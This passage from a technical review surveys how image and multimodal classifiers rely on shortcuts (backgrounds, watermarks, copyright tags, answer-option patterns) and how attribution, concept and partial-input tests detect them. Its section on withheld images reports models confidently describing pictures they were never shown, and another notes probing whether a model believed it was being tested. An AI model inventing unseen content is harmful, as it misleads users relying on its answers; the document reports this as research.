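For the network trained on all of ImageNet, accuracy was 19.9 points lower on pictures with random backgrounds than on the originals. Accuracy fell by 13.9 points even when the new background came from the right category, so the misleading background accounts for the other 6.0. Without this control, a researcher would have attributed all 19.9 points to the background's category, more than three times as much. For the network trained on the nine categories, the gap between right-category and random backgrounds was 14.3 points. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet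 made this gap smaller.

Two of their best-known figures need careful interpretation. They write that a model required the background for about 35% of images, because it labelled the original correctly and the version with a random background wrongly. This count doesn't use the same-category control, so it includes failures that the pasting caused. They also found that 87.5% of objects had at least one background that would make a model name the background's category instead. That figure comes from a search for the worst case, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary change of scene would cause an error.

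Xiao and colleagues found that more accurate models were better at labelling pictures from the background alone and were less easily misled by a wrong background. Tian and colleagues' two correlations are consistent with both findings. A model can therefore become less easily misled by backgrounds while still learning to use them.

In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) replaced the choice between matching and random backgrounds with a scale. They removed the objects from ImageNet photographs, used software, under human supervision, to fill the gaps, and pasted in objects from other categories. For each background, they ranked the categories by distance from the original object's category. They tested 35 models on 953,862 such pictures.

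Every model's accuracy fell as the distance between object and background grew, by about 9 to 19 points from the nearest categories to the farthest. Bersch and colleagues checked whether the pasting could explain this. After they allowed for the object's size and position and for the difficulty of each background and cut-out, the average fall shrank from 14.5 points to 9.9. They calculated distance from the internal weights of ten image classifiers, and distances based on a dictionary of word meanings gave a different curve. Their scale therefore measures how dissimilar the object and background are to classifiers, which may differ from how people would judge the mismatch.

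They also tested objects and backgrounds separately. When the models saw only the object, on black, white or random noise, their accuracy was about 12 to 16 points lower than on the original photographs. The three fills gave similar results, so the loss is not specific to flat colour. When shown only the background, six of the models chose the right label 13.3% of the time on average, compared with about 0.1% expected by chance with 1,000 categories.

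A study of vision transformers by Bersch and colleagues suggests that a network can detect an object and still give the image the wrong label. These networks divide an image into small squares and combine the information from them into one summary. In some errors, many of the squares still indicated the right object, but the summary indicated a different one. A rule that used the squares to choose between the network's top two labels corrected 4,277 of these errors and made 456 correct answers wrong, although the researchers chose the rule using the same pictures they tested it on.

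### The same label from a different region

A classifier can also give the same label while relying on a different part of the picture. Most metamorphic tests of image classifiers rotate, blur or brighten a picture and check only the label. In *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2022) describe a network that correctly labelled a hummingbird from its head and body. When they rotated the picture, the network still labelled it "hummingbird", but because of a flower with a similar outline. The label stayed the same when they erased everything except the flower.

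To find such cases, they used an attribution method to mark the regions that supported each label, and measured how far the regions for the original and altered pictures overlapped:

overlap = (area in both regions) / (area in at least one region)

If one region has 100 pixels, the other has 80, and they share 30, the overlap is 30/150, or 0.2. Students with experience in computer vision compared thousands of pairs, and nearly all of the students saw a different basis when the overlap was below 0.2, so Yuan and colleagues chose that value as the threshold. In their tests of ten networks, only about 1.5% of the alterations changed the label, but the overlap was below 0.2 in 20 to 30% of the remaining cases.

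Unlike Tian and colleagues' method, this test does not require anyone to mark the object, but it detects only changes in what the network relies on. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a network relying on the same wrong region in both pictures would pass. The test would also fail a network that switched between two intended features. The 20 to 30% therefore measures how unstable the basis is, and some unknown part of it is harmless. The figure also depends on the attribution method. Yuan and colleagues checked the marked regions by showing the network only those regions, which preserved the label at least 95% of the time, and by masking them, which changed it at least 91% of the time. Both checks hide part of the picture, so they have the same weakness as the flat fills.

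The relation is even harder to choose for text. *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) describes removing or weakening the word that most influenced a label, and treats a changed label as a possible sign of a shortcut, provided that the sentence still means the same. Tian and colleagues had tentatively suggested nearly the opposite rule for language, that corrupting the content words should change the answer. If the influential word in a review is "dreadful", a changed label may be what the designers want. The tester therefore has to decide which words matter before interpreting the result.

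### Background as legitimate evidence

These tests leave open whether a network should ignore the background. People use surroundings to identify things they can't see clearly, and Xiao and colleagues call reliance on background "a nuanced question". *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2025) gives examples on both sides. The people beside a dog may be the only way to tell which dog it is. But in a photograph of a cheetah taken after a snowfall in South Africa, the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard.

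In *Contextual Reliability*, Ghosal, Setlur and colleagues (2023) argue that no fixed list of good and bad features can cover such cases. A self-driving car should usually ignore the speed of the car in the next lane, because that car may be slowing to turn or running a red light. At a pedestrian crossing, however, the other car's braking may be the only sign of a pedestrian the self-driving car can't see. It would therefore be dangerous for a system either to always ignore the other car or to always copy it.

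Whether the background should decide the label depends on how clearly the bird can be seen. Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and 95% of each appear on the matching background. A forest background then favours "landbird" by 19 to 1. If a clear view of the bird favours "waterbird" by 99 to 1, and the two pieces of evidence are independent given the kind of bird, the odds are 99 to 19 for a waterbird, a probability of about 84%. If the bird is too blurred to favour either label, the odds are 19 to 1 for a landbird. The background has the same weight in both cases, but it decides the label only in the second. However, these odds would mislead a classifier in a place where birds and backgrounds are unrelated.

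Ghosal and colleagues tested a version of this problem with Waterbirds, the set of pasted birds described earlier. They blurred and cropped 5% of the birds, put blurred and clear pictures in separate groups, and measured accuracy in the group where it was lowest. Ordinary training reached 67%. Group DRO, which had greatly improved worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds, reached only 60%. Their own method, which predicts which features should count in each picture and then trains a classifier to ignore the others, reached 72.8%. A version of group DRO that was given labels for the blurred training pictures did about as well, at 73%.

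The improvement is modest, but the fall with group DRO shows that a correction aimed at the background can do harm when the background is needed. The proposed method still required people to state which features should count in 10% of the training pictures. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (2024) takes another approach, modelling the object by itself alongside the full image so that a system can use context without depending on it completely.

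Whether a classifier can legitimately use the background also depends on what the labels are for. Someone sorting holiday photographs wants the most probable label and may welcome any evidence that improves it. An ecologist who wants to know whether gulls are moving inland needs labels based on the birds themselves. If the classifier called every inland bird a landbird because of the trees, its mistakes would hide the change she was looking for. Tian and colleagues' relations suit her purpose, but a prediction that breaks the object-only relation may be acceptable for sorting holiday photographs.

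A related dispute concerns features inside the object. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) studied images altered almost invisibly to make a classifier give a wrong label. They attribute such failures to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label well but that people can't recognise and a tiny change can destroy. In one experiment, they altered images so that a classifier would give a chosen wrong label, such as "cat" for a dog, and then trained networks on the images with those wrong labels. The networks still did well on ordinary images, so the faint patterns must have carried real information about the categories.

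If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a network can use only the object's own pixels and still rely on patterns that nobody intended, and covering the background would not reveal this. They argue that these patterns really do predict the label, as a cat's ears do, and that people exclude them because they want a classifier that responds to what people can see and that small changes can't fool.

Later work disputes how much this explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the patterns are useful in the way ordinary image features are. If they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates altered images that exploit such features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in a particular network. Likewise, when a grey rectangle changes the label in a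 covering test, it may have hidden a feature the network was using, or it may have hit a blind spot that had nothing to do with the original prediction.

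## Explanations of what a model used

A covering test examines only the part of the picture the tester chooses to hide. Feature attribution scores every part of the input by how much it contributed to the prediction. For a photograph, researchers usually show the scores as a heat map, like those Gao and colleagues asked people to review. Someone looking at the map may notice a cue that no tester thought to hide.

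We can ask of any such explanation whether it is true of the model and whether the features it names are the intended ones. Suppose a heat map for a photograph of a cow highlights the grass. If the classifier did use the grass, the explanation is accurate and the classifier has a fault, but if it used the cow, the explanation is wrong and the classifier may be fine. A person looking at the map can tell that grass is the wrong feature, but not whether the classifier used it.

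### How attribution methods assign scores

Some attribution methods calculate how much the output would change if a pixel changed slightly. Others divide up the output itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts with a network's score for a label and passes it backwards through the layers. Each unit receives a share in proportion to what it contributed:

relevance of unit i = sum over the units j it feeds of (contribution of i to j / all contributions to j) × (relevance of j)

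Suppose a network gives "cow" a score of 10, of which 8 came from internal unit A and 2 from unit B. The grass supplied three-quarters of A's input and a fifth of B's, and the animal supplied the rest. The grass gets credit for 0.75 × 8 + 0.2 × 2 = 6.4 of the score, and the animal gets credit for 3.6. These shares add up to 10, but many other divisions would too, and different attribution methods produce different ones.

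*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz, 2022) proposes two measures of whether an explanation is true of a model. Consistency is the share of inputs with the same explanation that get the same label. Sufficiency is the share of all inputs to which the explanation applies that get that label, including inputs given a different explanation. Suppose 100 pictures are given the explanation "contains a zebra", and a landscape classifier labels 95 of them "savannah". Consistency for "savannah" is 95%. If another 100 pictures contain a zebra but were given other explanations, and the classifier labels 55 of them "savannah", sufficiency is 150 out of 200, or 75%.

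Both measures depend on which pictures the tester uses, and Dasgupta and colleagues advise measuring them again in each new setting. If every zebra in the collection stands in tall grass and no other picture shows tall grass, the explanation "contains a zebra" could score 100% on both measures even if the classifier responds only to the grass.

### The copyright tag

The best-known discovery made with heat maps is that a classifier recognised horses partly by a photographer's copyright tag. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs with 20 categories of object. One was a neural network already trained on a larger collection. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises small patches of a picture statistically.

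Lapuschkin and colleagues report that the network and the Fisher vector classifier were almost equally good at ranking pictures of horses above other pictures, with average precisions of 81.60% and 80.45%. But in some pictures, the network's LRP heat map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the lower left corner, where there was a copyright tag. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and nobody had noticed that these tags were associated with the category.

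The researchers then edited pictures to check what the maps suggested. When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed the label from "car" to "horse". These edits are better evidence of the classifier's reliance on the tag than the heat map is, but they are individual examples and don't show how many predictions depended on it. The classifier can't have relied on the tag alone, because about four-fifths of the horse photographs didn't have one.

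Lapuschkin and colleagues also devised spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, to sort heat maps when there are too many to study one by one. It makes a heat map for every picture in a category, shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones for a person to inspect. For the Fisher vector classifier's horse pictures, SpRAy was given no information about the tag, and its groups corresponded to four strategies: recognising a horse and rider, a tag in an upright picture, a tag in a wide picture, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

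SpRAy also found a cue that the researchers had missed when they inspected the network's heat maps by hand. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had extended non-square ones by repeating the pixels at their edges. In photographs of aeroplanes, this usually produced plain blue borders, and the network had learned to use them. Changing how the borders were filled strongly affected the network's output.

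A person still has to decide what each group means and whether its features are legitimate. SpRAy compares shrunken maps position by position, which probably explains why tags in upright and wide pictures formed separate groups. A cue that could appear anywhere would be harder to find. SpRAy also failed on some of Delzer and Bender's datasets, where complex features and very small groups caused difficulty.

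### Models trained without labels

Many classifiers now use a model that has learned from large amounts of data without category labels. This model turns each picture into a list of numbers, and developers train a small classifier on those numbers. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) investigated whether the underlying model can already contain the fault, using a version of LRP that explains why a model represents two pictures as similar.

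One dataset combined 2,597 chest X-rays without COVID-19 from one source with 535 from a second source, which included patients with and without the disease. A classifier built on PubMedCLIP, a model for medical images, had an accuracy of 88.6% when both classes counted equally. It was right on every image from the first source, but its accuracy on the second was 75.2%, and it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 40% of that source's uninfected patients. The explanations indicated that PubMedCLIP represented two infected patients' X-rays as similar because both contained written annotations.

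The general-purpose model CLIP also responded to text. It represented two garbage trucks as similar partly because of a logo in the corner of both pictures. A classifier built on CLIP identified eight kinds of truck with 85.0% accuracy, which fell to 80.5% when the researchers put the logo on every picture. Two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, used the truck itself. But on photographs of fish, all three models responded to the people in the pictures and hardly at all to the fish.

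The same problem affects systems that look for defects in manufactured goods by comparing each new picture with pictures of sound products. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found cases of it in every model it examined. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple detector whose pixel-level heat maps mostly highlighted the defects. When they broke the explanation down by coarse and fine patterns instead of by location, they found that the detector also relied on irrelevant fine detail across the picture. After they switched to a better method of resizing pictures, which smooths such detail away, the share of defective products the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

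A heat map can therefore highlight the right region and still leave out much of what the model used. In both the truck and defect cases, the explanation suggested a change to the data, and performance fell after that change, which supported the explanation.

### Testing the explanations

An explanation can look convincing without depending on the model. An edge detector, for example, produces neat maps of objects just by tracing the outlines in a picture. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues argued that an explanation must at least change when the model does. Their simplest example is the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its gradient-based explanation is the pair of weights (w₁, w₂), so the explanation changes whenever the learned weights do.

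They proposed two tests, which the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) describes:

- **Parameter randomisation:** the tester replaces the network's learned weights with random ones, either one layer at a time or progressively through the whole network, and compares the heat maps before and after.
- **Data randomisation:** the tester trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels, and compares its maps with those of the original network.

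If a method's maps stay the same when the network's parameters are randomised, they can't show what the network learned. Two popular methods, guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM, failed this test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) made that result less certain by finding that it depends on the task. The study used pictures with more than one object, and separate networks trained to name different objects in the same picture. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that determined each network's label, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. It passed this version of the test, as did the plain gradient method.

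Passing a sanity check is weak evidence that a saliency map shows what a model used. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that for integrated gradients, a widely used method, randomizing the last layer was enough to bring the correlation between the original and new maps close to zero. This shows that the map depends on the weights, but meaningless noise calculated from the weights would also pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) goes too far in taking a low similarity between maps to suggest that the highlighted regions are the ones its model uses.

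In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test that recreates the copyright-tag case under controlled conditions. They used 9,600 photographs of cats and dogs and a translucent watermark. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In another, half of the dogs and half of the cats had it, so it carried no information about the animal. A third training set had no watermarks. The table shows how often the resulting networks rated a random dog picture as more dog-like than a random cat picture.

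| Training pictures | Tested with watermark mostly on dogs | Tested with watermark equally on both | Tested with no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 92.3% | 79.0% | 86.3% |
| Watermark equally on both | 88.7% | 88.6% | 89.2% |
| No watermark | 84.7% | 87.1% | 89.8% |

The networks in the first row had clearly learned to use the watermark, because their performance fell sharply when it stopped indicating a dog. Those in the second row did equally well with or without it. A good explanation should distinguish the two. Clark and colleagues applied five attribution methods, including the version of LRP that had highlighted the copyright tag, and calculated:

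relative importance = (average score in the watermarked area) / (average score in the whole picture)

Relative importance was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, regardless of how the network had been trained. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67% of the variation in relative importance. Whether the network had learned from an informative or an uninformative watermark explained only 2 to 3%. A simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network, gave similar results to the attribution methods.

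The researchers also reversed the way they encoded brightness, so that dark pixels rather than light ones had high values. The pictures contained the same information, and the retrained networks performed about as well. But two of the five methods now gave the watermarked area less importance than the same area without a watermark, and a third did so for the networks trained on pictures with watermarks. Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods mostly highlight whatever stands out in the picture.

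The comparison covered one kind of network and used only the size of each score, not its sign, so a map in which the watermark was evidence for "dog" looked the same as one in which it was evidence against. The networks that had never seen a watermark also did worse when one appeared, so a map that highlighted it was partly right about them. In the first two rows, the methods could barely distinguish a network that had learned a shortcut from one that had not, which is stronger evidence against them.

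This finding makes the original horse heat map weaker evidence that the classifier relied on the tag. The edited pictures show that it did, but a heat map might have highlighted the tag even if the classifier hadn't relied on it. The neural network's map did not highlight the tag, which seems to count against that possibility. However, Lapuschkin and colleagues used different versions of LRP for the two classifiers, so some of the difference between the maps may come from the explanation method.

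An explanation can also describe a model accurately yet wrongly suggest that it uses a shortcut. Suppose one pixel's value is the animal's brightness plus the watermark's, and the pixel beside it shows only the watermark. If the animal contributes 1 and the watermark 3, the values are 4 and 3. A network can recover the animal's brightness by subtracting the second pixel from the first. A faithful explanation would give the second pixel a score of −3, although the network uses it only to remove the watermark. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. Penalising the network for using it would make its predictions worse.

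### Cues that nobody suspects

Heat maps would be most useful for finding cues that developers don't already know about. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations could reveal such cues. They planted cues in real pictures, trained models that verifiably relied on them, and assessed three kinds of explanation: feature attribution, scores for how much a model responds to a named concept, and lists of the training examples that most influenced a prediction. All three were ineffective when the user didn't know what the cue was, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on a planted cue when it didn't.

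SpRAy found the aeroplane borders although no one had suspected them, which contradicts the strongest reading of this result. But plain borders occupy a definite place in the picture, which a group of heat maps can all highlight, whereas blur is a property of the whole background. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in its subtitle that some explanations may still detect unknown cues, and proposes a single score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do so.

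Attribution scores are also mathematically limited in what they can reveal. Many methods are complete, meaning that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank picture. The table shows three models with a single input feature, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the actual input.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 0.5 | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Attribution score at 1 |
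|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 |

Completeness forces all three scores to be 1, but slightly increasing the feature raises A's output, leaves B's unchanged and lowers C's. Someone who knows only the score can't tell which will happen. Running the model once more, with the feature at 1.1, would show them.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024). They assume the method is complete and linear, meaning that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. Integrated gradients and SHAP, two of the most widely used methods, meet both conditions. They also assume the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet. Under these assumptions, using the scores to infer how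 a model behaves near a given input can be no better than random guessing. The theorems also cover attempts to identify unintended cues.

These theorems do not imply that every heat map is wrong. For example, a user who knows that the model is linear can tell from the score how the output will change. The theorems also do not apply to plain gradients, which are not complete. Given these results, a developer who wants to know whether a classifier responds to a tag should state that question exactly and then run the classifier on pictures with and without the tag.

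### Explanations in terms of concepts

A heat map shows where the important pixels are but not what about them matters. If a cow's head is highlighted, the classifier could be using the head's shape, its colour or the texture of its fur. Concept-based methods are meant to name that property. Most work by finding patterns of activity inside the network, as Kuwajima and colleagues did when they described a classifier's internal features in words. But one internal unit may respond to several unrelated things, and units in different networks don't correspond to each other.

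Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, avoid this by defining the concepts in the input itself. They start with a dictionary of elements, such as short strokes at various angles, and describe each picture as a weighted sum of a few of them:

picture = (weight 1 × element 1) + (weight 2 × element 2) + … + remainder

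The remainder makes the sum match the picture exactly, so the model's output doesn't change. An attribution method then scores the elements instead of the pixels. In the simplest version, an element's score is how much the model's output falls when the researcher subtracts that element from the picture.

The researchers tested the method, called DictXAI, by adding a watermark to every handwritten 6 in a training set. They removed the dictionary elements most responsible for the watermark from the training pictures, trained a new network, and tested it on digits where the watermark appeared equally often in every class. With three kinds of watermark, the new network's best accuracy was within 0.7 percentage points of a network trained on clean pictures. This required removing 1.0 to 5.8% of the elements, whereas LRP's best results required 5.7 to 9.6% of the pixels to be removed.

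The experiment shows that DictXAI can separate a known watermark from a digit. It does not test whether someone would discover the watermark, because the researchers gave the program the watermark's exact location. They also chose how much to remove based on accuracy on test pictures in which the watermark was unrelated to the digit. A developer who didn't know about the watermark couldn't make such a test.

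In another experiment, a network classified heartbeats by whether one part of the signal was narrow or wide, with 95.03% accuracy. Ordinary LRP mostly highlighted the tall parts of the signal. DictXAI, with a dictionary of 300,000 waveforms, indicated that the network mainly detected wide waveforms, which is more informative because the task was about width. But this result depended on the dictionary containing waveforms of different widths. Schnake and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed dictionary can't capture a component it doesn't contain. The method may therefore miss an unexpected cue.

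### Descriptions of internal states in words

Researchers can also describe a language model's internal states in ordinary language, using natural language autoencoders, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the state at one layer of the model as a long list of numbers. One adapted copy of the model turns this list into a short English description, and a second copy estimates the numbers from the description alone. Training reduces the squared difference between the original and estimated lists. For three versions of Anthropic's model Claude, the estimated lists captured about 60 to 80% of the variation in the originals.

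Šekrst and Geld argue that successful recovery does not show how the model reached its output. Their example is a description with two parts: a state responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to identify the state, so the second, which is a claim about what the state does, could be false without making the recovery any worse.

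The same problem could arise with an unintended cue. Suppose an internal state represents grass, and every cow in the data stands on grass. The description "there is a cow" would be a false explanation of the state, but it might still get a high recovery score because the second copy could use it to recover the state almost perfectly.

Anthropic's researchers removed individual claims from the descriptions and measured how much the recovery error rose. It rose more when they removed true claims about the text the model had read than when they removed false ones. Removing false claims related to the text also raised it more than removing unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the original state, and that truth helps only because true claims tend to be closer. The trends were noisy, and the test did not include claims about the model's own processing.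 The rate of invented details stayed flat during training.

A better test changes the model's internal state and checks whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts. In one experiment that Šekrst and Geld recount, researchers asked a version of Claude for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their analysis suggested that the model first represented Texas and then answered "Austin". When they replaced the internal feature for Texas with the one for California, the model answered "Sacramento", as the explanation predicted.

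Anthropic's researchers used similar tests on their descriptions. One description, of a model's state partway through a rhyming couplet, said that the model planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", converted both versions of the description back into numbers, and used the difference to alter the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time, which is good evidence that the state influences the choice of word. The researchers recommend treating the descriptions as hypotheses and checking them by other means.

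Šekrst and Geld's objection is strongest where such a check is hard to design. For example, Anthropic's researchers also used the descriptions to estimate whether a model believed it was being tested. The estimates changed as expected when the researchers made the prompts more realistic. But a state that only reflected how artificial the prompts looked would have changed in the same way, so the experiment could not show that the model's state was a belief about being tested.

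## Withholding the image or the question

Many tests give a model two inputs, such as an X-ray and a question about it, to find out whether it can use both. In a partial-input test, the tester withholds one input and asks for an answer anyway. If the model still does well, a high score on the full test is not evidence that it can use both. Unlike covering part of a photograph, this test does not require anyone to locate the object first.

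### Half of a sentence pair

Researchers who study natural language inference made the method well known. In this task, a model reads a premise, such as "Two dogs are running through a field", and a hypothesis, then decides whether the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or possibly true (neutral). The hypothesis alone should not be enough to determine the answer.

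Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On SNLI, a collection of about 570,000 sentence pairs, it labeled 67.0% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, did the same with a neural network on ten collections. The network did better than always choosing the most common label on six of them. On one, it scored 86.6%, higher than the best published result for models given both sentences.

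The cues came from how people wrote the hypotheses. For SNLI, online workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. Gururangan and colleagues found that contradictions often contained words like "nobody" or "sleeping", while entailed hypotheses used general words like "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral hypotheses tended to be longer, partly because workers added a reason or purpose. The example in the workers' instructions followed some of the same patterns.

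A low score on a partial-input test does not prove that a dataset is free of cues. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) describes a version of SNLI with a code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. The two words identified the label only in combination. A model that saw only one sentence could not use the code, while a model that saw both could score 100% without understanding either sentence.

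### A twentieth of the pixels

Carter, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, withheld most of each photograph in CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. Their program masked pixels one at a time, each time removing the one that mattered least to a trained network's confidence in its own label, until 5% remained. Four people shown samples of the results named the right category only 19.2% of the time. But new networks of one design, trained and tested on the remaining pixels, were 95.0% accurate, compared with 95.2% for networks that used whole photographs. On ImageNet, networks given 10% of the pixels were 71.4% accurate, compared with about 77% for a network given whole pictures.

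The network that guided the choice of pixels in these results had seen the whole picture, so the positions of the chosen pixels could indicate its answer. If they tended to be near the top for ships and near the bottom for frogs, a new network could learn that pattern without recognising either. The results therefore do not show that any 5% of a picture is enough. When Carter and colleagues kept a random 5% instead, accuracy with the same design was 51.3%, which is still five times the 10% expected from guessing and is a fairer estimate of how much so few pixels reveal.

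The remnants are also poor evidence of what networks normally rely on. A second network of the same design, trained on whole pictures, correctly labelled only 25.8% of the first network's remnants.

### Medical questions without the picture

Recent studies have withheld images from models that accept both pictures and text. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on multiple-choice questions from two medical journals, NEJM and JAMA. Each question describes a case and includes at least one medical image. The researchers also picked out 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. The table gives accuracy with and without images for three of the models.

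| Questions | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAMA | 86.6% / 82.9% | 84.8% / 74.9% | 84.8% / 82.7% |
| NEJM | 80.9% / 67.6% | 80.0% / 65.0% | 80.9% / 67.0% |
| The 175 that need the image | 66.3% / 37.7% | 67.4% / 37.1% | 61.7% / 37.7% |

The small drop on JAMA could be harmless, because a detailed case history may legitimately point to the diagnosis. The results on the 175 questions are harder to explain that way, because guessing among five options would get about 35 right, but GPT-5 got 66 right without the images.

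Further tests suggest that GPT-5 was using the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its accuracy without the image fell to 20%, the level expected from guessing. With the image, the same change made the questions easier, and accuracy rose to 90.9%. GPT-5 may have learned which options usually go together, or it may have seen the published questions during training. When the researchers only reordered the options, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without the image, a drop small enough that chance could explain part of it.

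Accuracy without the image also depends on how often a model answers. GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the 175 questions because it often refused to answer, which is arguably the right response when the X-ray is missing.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models 200 questions about images that they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, gave a Texas licence plate number.

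Asadi and colleagues then tested four models on six sets of questions about images or videos. Without the pictures, the models kept 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on average. GPT-5.1 did worse on most kinds of question when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess, so a tester who announces the missing image may underestimate how many questions a model can answer without it.

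In one experiment, they trained a text-only language model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 questions about chest X-rays from the ReXVQA collection. They never gave it an X-ray. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the larger models they compared it with, and radiologists by more than 10% on average.

This is strong evidence that the wording of ReXVQA's questions and options gives away many of the answers. The larger models did not have the same training, so it is not evidence that they used the same cues. The comparison with the radiologists was also unequal, because they had not first studied 100,000 of the questions and their answers.

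### Allowing for lucky guesses

The figure of 70 to 80% is less dramatic than it sounds. Asadi and colleagues calculated it as a simple ratio:

share kept = (accuracy without the image) / (accuracy with the image)

A model can get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, so a model whose usual accuracy is 60% would keep 42% of it (25/60). VQA-RAD, one of the six sets, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model whose usual accuracy is 70% would keep 71% of it by guessing (50/70).

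Subtracting the accuracy expected from guessing corrects for this:

corrected share = (accuracy without the image − chance) / (accuracy with the image − chance)

The corrected share is zero for a model that only guesses when the image is withheld. The article gives enough detail to calculate this share for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions. Each question has five options, so chance accuracy is 20%.

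| Model | With images | Without images | Share kept | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

The corrected shares are still large, so the main finding holds, but the differences between models matter more than the average suggests. In the last row, images added 39.9 points to Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy of 37.9% without them. This conflicts with Asadi and colleagues' claim that every model's accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. The counts behind these figures come from a later experiment in the article, which may have used a separate run.

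### Training a blind model on the test set

Withholding the image shows what a model can already answer without it, but not how much a model could learn to answer from patterns in the questions. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that designers measure this before they release a test. They divide the test questions into five parts, train a text-only model on the questions and answers in four of them, and test it on the fifth. They repeat this with a different part held out each time, so that every question is answered by a model that was not trained on it.

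They compared the language model Qwen2-7B's scores before and after this training. For multiple-choice questions, the score is the average probability the model gave to the right option.

| Test | Before training | After training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (space and distance in videos of rooms) | 24.7 | 42.7 | +17.9 |
| CV-Bench (basic visual skills) | 47.3 | 60.3 | +13.1 |
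| MMStar (questions chosen to need the image) | 24.2 | 29.5 | +5.4 |
| MMMU (college-level subjects) | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

VSI-Bench and CV-Bench use questions generated from templates, which left regular patterns in the answers. In VSI-Bench, the answer to more than half of the counting questions is "2". In CV-Bench, 64 questions ask whether a book or another object is closer, and the book is the right answer to 60 of them.

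The method also helps distinguish such patterns from general knowledge. Training hardly changed the score on MMMU, yet GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images. It could probably answer many of them from general knowledge, just as a person can estimate the height of a refrigerator without seeing it. A designer can remove a pattern by balancing the answers, but has to rewrite questions that can be answered from general knowledge.

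A model can learn such patterns without access to the test itself. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions that they made with VSI-Bench's templates. Its score on VSI-Bench rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them, so most of the apparent improvement in understanding space could have come from the text.

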